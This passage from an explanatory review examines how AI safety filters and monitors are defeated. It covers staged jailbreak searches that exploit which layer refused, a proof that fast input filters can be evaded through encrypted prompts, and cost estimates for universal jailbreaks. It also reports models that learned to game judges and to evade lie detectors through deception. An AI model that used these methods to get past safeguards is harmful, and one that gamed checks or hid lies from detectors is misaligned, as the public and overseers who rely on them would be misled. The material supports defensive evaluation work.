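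Most individual submissions failed. In the scenario that tested PromptGuard, between 1% and 24% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model. For five of the six models, the success rate was higher with the detector than without it. This is probably because different people, with different amounts of practice, attempted the two versions, rather than because the detector helped attackers. The competition is therefore better evidence that attacks can succeed than of how often they do.

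### Layered pipelines and what a refusal reveals

Feedback can greatly weaken the protection that operators often hope to get from combining several imperfect filters. Suppose a pipeline has two filters, and each independently passes one in a thousand of an attacker's candidates. Blind search then needs about a million candidates to get past both. But if the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt, and can keep what worked against the first while varying the rest, the expected number falls to about 2,000, because the attempts needed for each filter are added rather than multiplied.

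In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of staged search on pipelines they built from openly available models. A smaller model filtered the input to the generative model, Qwen3-14B, and another filtered its output. They set the thresholds so that every pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests. They call this rate impractically high, so the test favoured the defence.

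Even non-adaptive attacks, which make no adjustment for the filters, got past every existing open guard model tested. The strongest filter was Gemma 2 9B, a general model given a written prompt and a few examples but no special training. It did better than ShieldGemma, a guard model fine-tuned from the same base. On ClearHarm, a set of requests with no plausible harmless purpose, the pipeline with the Gemma 2 filters reduced the success rate of the best non-adaptive attack to 0%, even with 40 rewordings of each request.

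A static evaluation would have stopped at that result. The staged search, which attacked the components one at a time, reached 71% on the same pipeline and requests. It needed only yes-or-no verdicts and the knowledge of which component had blocked each attempt. A single verdict reveals little, but an attacker can use verdicts on many requests to measure what share get through, then search for changes that gradually raise it. This partly makes up for not having a confidence score.

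The 71% result comes from the most successful of the four versions of the attack that McKenzie and colleagues ran in full. Even that version was less successful than the simpler attack had been on the model without filters, because the changes that got past the filters also made the model less likely to give a useful harmful answer. The pipeline therefore still offered some protection after the attack had adapted to it.

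They also tried a transfer attack, which they developed on a substitute pipeline and then used on the real target. It succeeded on 33% of the requests, with only 40 queries to the target for each. However, to save time they had picked the most promising versions of the attack by testing them on the target's separate components. A true outsider would not have that access and might succeed less often.

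The output filter that McKenzie and colleagues tested read the whole answer at once and was not given the request that produced it. The Anthropic pipeline described earlier checks the text after every token, and McKenzie and colleagues say their transfer attack would not work against a streaming filter like that. The 71% result comes from one kind of pipeline, built from models with at most 14 billion parameters, but they report that attacks on separate components also exposed weaknesses in the deployed safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

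They mainly advise hiding which layer blocked a request. When they ran their tests, the API for Claude Opus 4 disclosed this directly, and an attacker could infer it for GPT-5. They recommend making all refusals look alike, whether from a filter or the model. They also recommend running every request through all the stages, because a quick refusal suggests that the first filter blocked it.

Both measures have drawbacks. Running the large model on requests that the input filter has already flagged wastes computing power. Uniform refusals make it harder for honest users to learn why their requests were refused, whereas Fable 5 users get a notice when their request is handed to a weaker model. Neither measure stops transfer attacks, because attackers can carry them out without knowing which layer blocked a request. To counter these attacks, McKenzie and colleagues suggest withholding filters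 and closely related models from the public and training the filters on private data, so that an attacker's substitute resembles the target less.

### A proof that some filters cannot work

Experiments can show only that particular filters fail, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, offer a mathematical argument that filters outside a model cannot guarantee safety in general. Their main result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, and using more processors at once doesn't shorten the time.

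The standard example uses a number n that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. The puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, raised to the power 2^t, is divided by n. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r t times, one step after another. The maker knows the primes and can first reduce the exponent to its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker reduces the exponent from 1,024 to 4, because the remainder of 1,024 on division by 60 is 4, and gets 2⁴ = 16 at once. With very large primes and a large t, the difference in effort becomes enormous.

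Ball and colleagues prove a limit on filters that run much faster than the language model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of malicious prompts that make it produce harmful output, and no such filter can tell the two sources apart. In the proof, the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt contain an encrypted request and a puzzle that unlocks it, which the model has enough time to solve but the filter does not.

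If the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key, even a filter with far more computing power than the model fails, and the proof needs only weaker, more widely accepted cryptographic assumptions. For output filters, another theorem constructs a model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from another model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

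In the theorem on output filters, harm depends on a measure that neither the model nor the filter has access to. For example, the text of a business plan may not show what its consequences would be. Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore has little bearing on an answer that openly explains how to make a weapon, the kind of answer most of the filters described so far are meant to catch.

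The theorem on input filters proves that a model exists for which filtering fails, but not that existing models are like this. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial before somebody exploited them, and cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a filter as a guarantee, but an operator can't use it to estimate how often a particular filter will fail.

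The theorem also applies only to a filter that is much faster than the model and has no access to its internals. The proof doesn't cover a classifier that reads the model's activations, since that classifier could use the model's work on the puzzle. It also doesn't cover an output filter, which can still block a plainly dangerous answer after the model has decoded the request.

However, the condition about speed is realistic. McKenzie and colleagues expect most operators to choose filters smaller than the model they guard, to keep delays and costs down. A large model may then understand a request that its filter does not, even if the request uses no cryptography. The proof deals with an extreme case of this difference in ability, and the difference is probably the most useful thing for designers to learn from it.

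### Breakable at what price

Neither a proof of this kind nor a test with ample resources shows how much effort and money an attack takes, so a defender can reply that a breakable filter may still require more than most attackers would put in.

That reply is a weak defense of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, because the search did not need its large budget. Successful searches on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of at most 46 queries against each detector, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The medians leave out failed searches and the cost of the language model that proposed the candidates, but they hardly suggest an expensive attack.

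The argument is stronger for the layered pipeline. The staged search on it took 507 hours on H100 graphics processors, compared with 15 for the transfer attack. At an assumed $3 an hour, the staged search would cost about $1,500 and the transfer attack $45. Even $1,500 is modest for a determined group. McKenzie and colleagues also looked for changes that would work across many harmful requests, so the attacker pays only once. A jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain is called universal.

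Computing time also leaves out the researchers' labour and the number of queries. The published settings for the staged search imply about 50,000 optimisation steps, each scored on 16 requests, which makes at least 800,000 queries if every run went its full length. The researchers ran the search on their own machines, where nobody was monitoring it, but the operator of a commercial service would have had hundreds of thousands of chances to notice and close the accounts.

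## What it has cost to defeat deployed filters

Filters on commercial services are harder to study than filters researchers run themselves, because outsiders can't inspect them and the operator may close researchers' accounts. Most of the evidence on what it takes to get past them comes from Anthropic's contests, a British government institute, and a public leaderboard that started in July 2026. These sources measure effort in hours, queries or dollars, and they define a successful break differently.

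### Two tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype in a bug bounty, and about 183 of them actively took part over two months. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that worked on all ten, but nobody found one. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the testing took roughly 4,720 hours, or about 26 hours per active participant.

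Sharma and colleagues graded participants' answers against those of a model with no safety training. They turned that model's answers to each question into a checklist of key information, then used a language model to measure how much of the checklist a participant's answer covered. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model did on average. Of the 113 reports that participants submitted, nine succeeded on more than six questions. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. Participants answered the easiest question successfully in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

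Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports gained points mostly by exploiting the grading checklist, which was easier to beat than the filters. They believe many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. They also replayed a tenth of the participants' prompts on different versions of the system. Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had changed the questions so much. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to 14%, and adding both filters lowered it to 0.5%.

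Anthropic asked for answers to every question because a non-expert who wants to make such a weapon needs help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. By the stricter standard, no participant got answers to more than six of the ten questions, even across all their reports. An attacker with an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps would have a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation, but only as an illustration. The prototype refused too much ordinary traffic to be deployed.

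In February 2025 Anthropic held a separate public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. All 339 passed the first question, so the count may leave out people who did not. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

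The two results are compatible. If people found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, one success in 3,700 hours would fit any rate between one per 660 hours and one per 146,000 hours, and no success in 4,720 hours would rule out only rates faster than about one per 1,600 hours. But the rate probably wasn't constant, since all four people who finished did so in the last two days, after they'd had time to learn what worked.

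Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, when it could have updated them in response to what it saw. But the participants had only a week, and a determined group could take much longer. Correcting the grader's mistakes would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions.

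### Expert hours

Specialists can be much faster than contest participants. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has its own experts look for universal jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares attacks on two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes to break because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The newer one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new technique.

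Two timings are weak evidence of a trend. A rough check can treat each figure as the result of a single search and assume that search times follow an exponential distribution, the usual model for waiting times. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, the newer one would still have taken at least 42 times as long in about 2% of such comparisons. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the true ratio could be anywhere from barely above one to more than a thousand. The institute doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies had different ones.

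By the time of that report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute cautions that the 40-fold comparison measures only whether a model complied with harmful requests. Compliance doesn't establish that the information was accurate or that a novice could use it.

The improvement was also uneven. Some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and a system that protected biology well was often much easier to break on other subjects. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, said jailbreaking one model for biological misuse took about five hours and attributed such gains to companies' targeted investment. The institute's data support that explanation. In a public attack competition, a model's general ability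 accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack.

In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. That is close to the time for biology in the earlier comparison, so at least one company's protection against hacking requests may have caught up. The two figures are hard to compare, though, because the article doesn't say how many requests the attack worked on.

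### A price in dollars

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tried to measure the cost of breaking four models' safeguards. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reported no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one existed, would cost an attacker more than $14,000. The cost was $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks, Grok's weakest domain, it was $24. These figures cover all of a model's safeguards, including its refusal training, so they don't isolate the cost of defeating the filters.

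Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They collected 67 known techniques, most of them public, which could be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five domains. To save money, they ran the full set of requests only for attacks that had already worked on at least half of two smaller samples.

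Automated graders classified answers as harmful or harmless. On 600 answers that people also labelled, the graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, so the jailbreak counts are more likely too low than too high.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini are the total cost of testing divided by the number found, which puts the totals at about $3,700 and $5,000. Grok's price is lower mostly because more attacks worked on it, and only slightly because its queries cost less.

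A simple average treats 63 versions of one idea as 63 separate discoveries, although an attacker needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first success. This attacker screens each attack on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on 103, which is enough to distinguish a true success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

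c × (8 + 95s) × n × r,

where c is the price of one attempt, s the share of attacks that pass the screen, n the expected number of attacks tried before one succeeds, and r a correction for near-duplicates, which is 1 when the successful attacks are all distinct and larger when they overlap.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of attacks pass the screen, one attack in 50 succeeds and r is 1.5. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per attack and about 1,300 attempts in all, for about $66. Without the screen, running every attack on 103 requests would cost about $390. In the estimates for Grok and Gemini, skipping the screen multiplied the cost by five to eleven.

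| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

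The two methods rank Grok's domains differently by cost. Cyber is the cheapest to break by the simple average, at $24, but the most expensive of the four breakable domains in the table, at $206. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just good enough, both of which the second method penalises. The $58 cited in FAR.AI's announcement bought an attack that was universal in at least one domain. The announcement says the attack worked across every domain, but the table shows that the search found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

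A developer can improve its safeguards in one domain without improving them in others. Ten of the tester's chosen attacks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains.

The formula would give an infinite cost where no attack succeeded, so Timm and colleagues instead calculated a lower bound with 95% confidence, using the same 3/n rule that applies to a run of failed attempts. The bound depends on the size of the test and is the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a success. It therefore can't be used to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or either of them against Grok on biology.

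### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

The prices are for an attacker who picks at random from a ready-made toolkit. A skilled attacker would do much better. Of the 500 attacks that the experienced tester chose, 231 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 on Grok 4.5. That is about three in four on Grok, compared with one in 16 of the random attacks. The tester mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

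Timm and colleagues left out searches that adapt to the target's responses, which they considered too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests. They acknowledged that such searches can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission matters most for the $14,200 bound, which applies only to someone drawing from the same pool of attacks. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reported an automated search that took about 660,000 queries and $330 against one deployed classifier, and 800,000 queries and $210 against another. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

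The cost formula also leaves out labour, the cost of building the toolkit, and the risk of losing an account. Timm and colleagues accept that the dollar figures are useful only for comparing models if an attacker doesn't have their tools. When they varied the formula's assumptions, the prices changed considerably but the models stayed in the same order.

### What the attacker gets for the money

A jailbreak that gets past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. The size of this drop in performance is called the jailbreak's capability cost. A large drop would protect the public even when the filter fails, because the attacker would be left with a less competent assistant.

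Cunningham and colleagues tested how two attacks that had defeated Anthropic's first generation of filters affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. The model normally answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Random guessing would give 25%. Because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, the researchers expected attackers to find others that reduced accuracy less.

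Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and five sets of mostly biological questions. On average, jailbreaks lowered the small model Haiku 4.5's score by 33.1% of its normal value, but lowered Opus 4.6's at maximum effort by only 7.7%. More capable models better handled the extra work of a complicated jailbreak.

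The strongest attack reduced ability by less than 5% on each of the three models that Anthropic's filters protected, and got 92% to 100% of harmful questions past the filter. These success rates come from only 25 questions, so they are imprecise. Most of the other attacks either failed against the filter or reduced the model's ability more. Several got between 52% and 92% of questions through but reduced ability by about a third. An attacker without the best methods therefore still faces a trade-off between getting past the filter and getting a good answer.

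Performance fell more on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond but 12.0% on a test that mostly requires recalling facts about biology. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training by 40% on average. The small losses on multiple-choice questions may therefore understate the damage to longer projects, which are closer to what an attacker would want help with.

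Even so, the loss of capability is weak protection. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions, so the attacker lost less capability than the gap between these two recent models. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release.

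### Whether hours, queries and dollars agree

Researchers seldom measure how hard the same filter is to break in more than one unit, but when they do, the results can depend on the unit. Cunningham and colleagues compared several of Anthropic's designs by counting serious jailbreaks per thousand test queries, which they call the vulnerability discovery rate. The rate was 0.0187 for an older pair of filters and 0.0089 for a newer design, which made the newer one about twice as hard to break. It was nearly four times as hard when measured by time, because universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours to find against the older filters and the only one found against the newer design took 100. A cheaper version of the newer design had almost the same rate per query, but serious jailbreaks of it took only 33 hours on average.

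These comparisons rest on few discoveries, 13 for the older filters and two for the newer design. If both had been equally easy to break, a result at least as favourable to the newer design would have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. Part of the disagreement between the units may therefore be noise.

Dollar cost can also distort comparisons of how hard filters are to defeat, because it depends on the price of a query. In the automated search by Davies and colleagues, the classifier that took more queries to defeat cost less to defeat, because each query cost about half as much. A company that lowers its prices makes its model cheaper to attack, even if the filter stays the same. Labour can easily cost more than the queries. At an assumed $100 an hour, the UK institute's seven hours would cost about $700, while the random search that found a jailbreak for Grok cost $58 in queries.

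Developing an attack is a one-time cost. If development costs F and each use against a new target costs c, then n targets cost F + nc in total, or F/n + c each. An attacker who wants to break one filter once bears all of F, unless someone else has already developed a working attack and published it. Prices that count only queries, like those on the leaderboard, include c but not F. The hours spent in Anthropic's contests include much of F, because participants had to find techniques that worked.

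The definition of success can matter as much as the unit. The bug bounty required answers to all ten questions, whereas FAR.AI required answers to 75% of the requests in a domain. By FAR.AI's standard, a bounty report that succeeded on eight of the ten questions would have counted as universal. In June 2026 Anthropic rejected a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. Anthropic blocks help with hacking activities such as penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Getting help with one of these defeats the filter but doesn't necessarily cause harm.

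The UK institute's measurements in hours and FAR.AI's in dollars agree on broad distinctions. Both show that a few systems are well defended while others can be broken with public techniques, and that biology is better protected than most other subjects. They are much less reliable for ranking two strong filters or for estimating how many times harder one is to break than another.

### Proposals for a common measure

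Companies mostly publish success rates, which don't measure the attacker's effort. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would still succeed 59% of the time against Astra, compared with more than 99% against Sol.

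OpenAI credits this gain to training the model itself. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model refused only 59% of OpenAI's test requests. FAR.AI and OpenAI used different attacks, but the results suggest that the filters around the model stopped much of what the model itself would not have refused.

In 2025 MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, proposed reporting a "Resilience Gap", the share of safe answers under normal conditions minus the share under attack. The measure uses publicly known attacks, so it has the weakness of any static test. It can also make a poor system look good. A model whose safe answers fall from 99% to 80% has a gap of 19 points, while one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of only five points, even though it is less safe in both conditions.

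*Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring the computation an attack uses, because success rates at a fixed number of queries ignore differences in computation between attacks. Its curves of risk against computation show that attacks need different amounts of computation for different categories of harm. Counting computation avoids the problem of changing prices, but it leaves out human work, which made up most of the effort in Anthropic's contests. Outsiders would also have to estimate the computation for commercial models whose size the company keeps secret.

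FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard instead of a single scale, requiring a model to withstand known attacks that other companies' deployed defences already stop. Failing the test shows that a developer has left out protection that others already use, but passing gives little evidence of how the model would hold up against attackers who adapt.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that each company publish several results together: how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs when they do, and how many harmless requests it refuses. The company would also report separately on each major form in which it offers a model. Separate results matter for a model like the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos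 5.1, which Anthropic released in two forms with different safeguards.

The leaderboard ranks models by the cost of breaking them, and it would be more useful if it also reported how often they refuse harmless requests. Fable 5, for example, was probably still blocking most biology questions when FAR.AI tested it in July. A filter that blocks nearly all biology questions is expensive to get past, but it also keeps legitimate biologists from using the model.

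## When the generator itself is selected or trained against the filter

Developers also put a filter under pressure when they use it to choose among a model's answers or to train the model. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), for example, used a moderation service's harm score directly as the reward for answers to harmful prompts in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Any harmful answer that the service scored as harmless would have earned the same reward as a safe one.

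### Choosing among finished answers

The mildest pressure comes from resampling. When the filter blocks an answer, the pipeline asks the model for another and continues until one passes. Let h be the share of the model's answers that are harmful, m the filter's miss rate and f its false positive rate. Among the answers that pass, the harmful share is

hm / [hm + (1 − h)(1 − f)].

If the model is harmful 1% of the time, and the filter misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones, about 0.05% of accepted answers are harmful. This share doesn't depend on the number of tries. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves a general version for tasks where a verifier, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each candidate. More samples raise the chance of submitting a correct answer, but only up to the share of accepted answers that are correct. *The Limits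 of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) had already identified the weakness of this method, which is that some wrong answers pass the verifier.

The average of 0.05% hides large differences between prompts. Suppose 90% of the model's answers to a prompt are harmful, and the filter misses each one independently with the same 5% chance. If the pipeline refuses after the first block, the user gets a harmful answer 4.5% of the time. If it instead resamples until an answer passes, it makes the repeated attempts that an attacker would otherwise have to make, and the figure rises to 31%. For a prompt with only harmful answers, resampling raises the figure from 5% to 100%.

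Best-of-n selection uses the filter's harm score instead of its verdict, generating n answers and serving the one with the lowest score. Iyengar shows that as n grows, the result depends only on how reliable the verifier (here, the filter) is on the answers it rates best, which may be better or worse than its average reliability. Suppose one answer in 1,000 falls in the group with the lowest harm scores, and a tenth of that group is harmful. At n = 1,000, at least one candidate comes from the group 63% of the time, so about 6% of served answers are harmful, although only 1% of the answers the model generates are. If almost none of the group were harmful, the same procedure would make the service much safer.

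### When fewer blocks look like progress

A developer can also fine-tune the model on answers that passed. If the model learned to reproduce those answers exactly, 0.05% of its output would be harmful, and a deterministic filter would pass all of the model's output. The block rate would fall to zero, but users would see as much harm as before. The model would already have learned the filter's effect in training, so a developer who counted the training and the filter as two barriers would be counting the same one twice.

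Reinforcement learning can go further, because it can make rare answers common. Suppose that after training with a penalty for flagged answers, the model still gives harmful answers 1% of the time, but those answers have changed so that the filter misses 60% of them. The table compares this result, per million answers, with training that makes harmful answers rarer.

| | Before training | Harm shifts past the filter | Harm becomes rarer |
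| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers produced | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| Answers blocked, rightly or wrongly | 10,490 | 4,990 | 4,990 |
| Harmful answers served | 500 | 6,000 | 210 |

In both cases the block rate falls from about 1.05% to 0.5%, but the harmful share of served answers rises from 0.05% to 0.6% in one and falls to 0.02% in the other. An operator who watches only the block rate can't tell which has happened.

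Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) show in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* how far an error rate measured through the filter can be from the true one. They had a small language model solve school mathematics problems, a second model check the solutions without seeing the answer key, and a stronger model replace the rejected solutions. They then retrained the small model on the replacements. The error rate of the delivered answers stayed near 3% when measured by the checking model, but ranged from 14% to 32% when measured against the answer key. The result rests on one training run, and it isn't a case of a model learning to evade a checker, because the retraining simply made the small model worse.

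The miss rate can also rise without training against the filter. The same checking model accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a solver with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. More capable models make subtler mistakes, so an operator who upgrades the generator but keeps the old filter may also change the miss rate.

### The over-optimization laws

The best-known measurements of the effects of this kind of pressure concern reward models, which score how much people would like an answer. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on its judgements, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the large model. The large model's score, which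 they treated as the true score, first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. To compute it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, and average over the optimized model's answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true score, counted from its starting value, follows

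d(a − bd) for best-of-n selection, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at a/b. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimization against them could go further before it did damage.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.8 nats at n = 16, about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000, the largest value tested. The divergence can be lower. If the model gives the same answer every time, choosing among copies changes nothing. By this formula, doubling d from its value at n = 1,000 would take about 50 billion samples, because the bound grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement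 learning moves further from the original model because each step starts from a model that earlier steps have already changed.

Gao and colleagues give two main reasons for the shape of the curves. The first is that part of any high score comes from error in the proxy. If the proxy's errors vary as much as true quality does, half of any gain in the proxy score is error, which slows the improvement in true quality but doesn't reverse it. The second, which they expect causes most of the later decline, is that some answers are unlike those in the proxy's training data, and the proxy's score may no longer track quality there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the law for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

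The 2022 experiments didn't yield a clean rule for how much optimization a given amount of training data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence allowed. The allowance should then grow only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify just 2.3 more nats. They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and the formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

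*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) explains why small scoring errors can have large effects. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the model's KL divergence from the original model. The optimal model under this rule multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the total to one. Errors in r therefore have an exponential effect on these multipliers. Suppose 0.05% of answers are harmful and score just 0.1 higher than all the others. Training that reached the optimum would raise their share to 0.14% with λ = 0.1, and to 92% with λ = 0.01.

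### How a filter differs from a reward model

These laws apply only partly to filters. They describe average quality, but harm is rare, so the average can improve while the few dangerous answers become more common. A pass/fail filter also gives no further reward once an answer passes, whereas a reward model can always give a higher score. The fitted values of a and b therefore don't help an operator predict when a particular filter will fail, although the basic warning still applies.

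Training against a filter can also make a model useless, because refusing every request is a reliable way to pass. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model using only a guard model's reward. The trained model refused about 96% of test prompts, up from 13% or less before training. When the training also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the refusal rate was 5% to 6%, and safety still improved substantially.

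A language model that judges whether answers are right is closer to a filter than a reward model is. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics, with no KL penalty, against fixed judges that never saw the correct answers. The judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers at the start and between 47% and 99% after 100 to 150 training steps. No pairing of model and judge raised true accuracy by more than four percentage points, and under the weakest judge accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger model for truly correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judges' rewards had limited that model's gains. The smaller model gained little even when it was rewarded for truly correct answers.

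More accurate judges held up better, though none held up fully. The strongest judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers at first and 47% later. Wang divides each increase by the largest increase possible from the starting rate, which gives 37% for this judge and 99% for the weakest. By that measure, the worked example's shift from 5% to 60% is 58%, which falls between the two. A shift of that size is therefore plausible for a judge under unrestrained training, at least in mathematics, where a wrong answer can look just like a right one.

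### Training with a detector in the loop

Whether a model trained against a lie detector becomes honest or evasive can depend on the detector's accuracy and on the details of training. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful answer with one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. The detector was a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

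If the detector catches a share t of lies, a random lie earns 2 − 3t points on average. That is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third, so above that threshold a model that couldn't predict which lies would pass should have become honest. But with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt, the model learned which lies would pass, and more than 85% of its answers were deceptive when the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. Against a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of its answers were deceptive.

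The same detector could fall on either side of that line, depending on its false-alarm rate. It caught about 68% of lies when set to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when set to flag 1%. The choice of false-alarm rate can therefore determine what the model learns, as well as how often users are inconvenienced.

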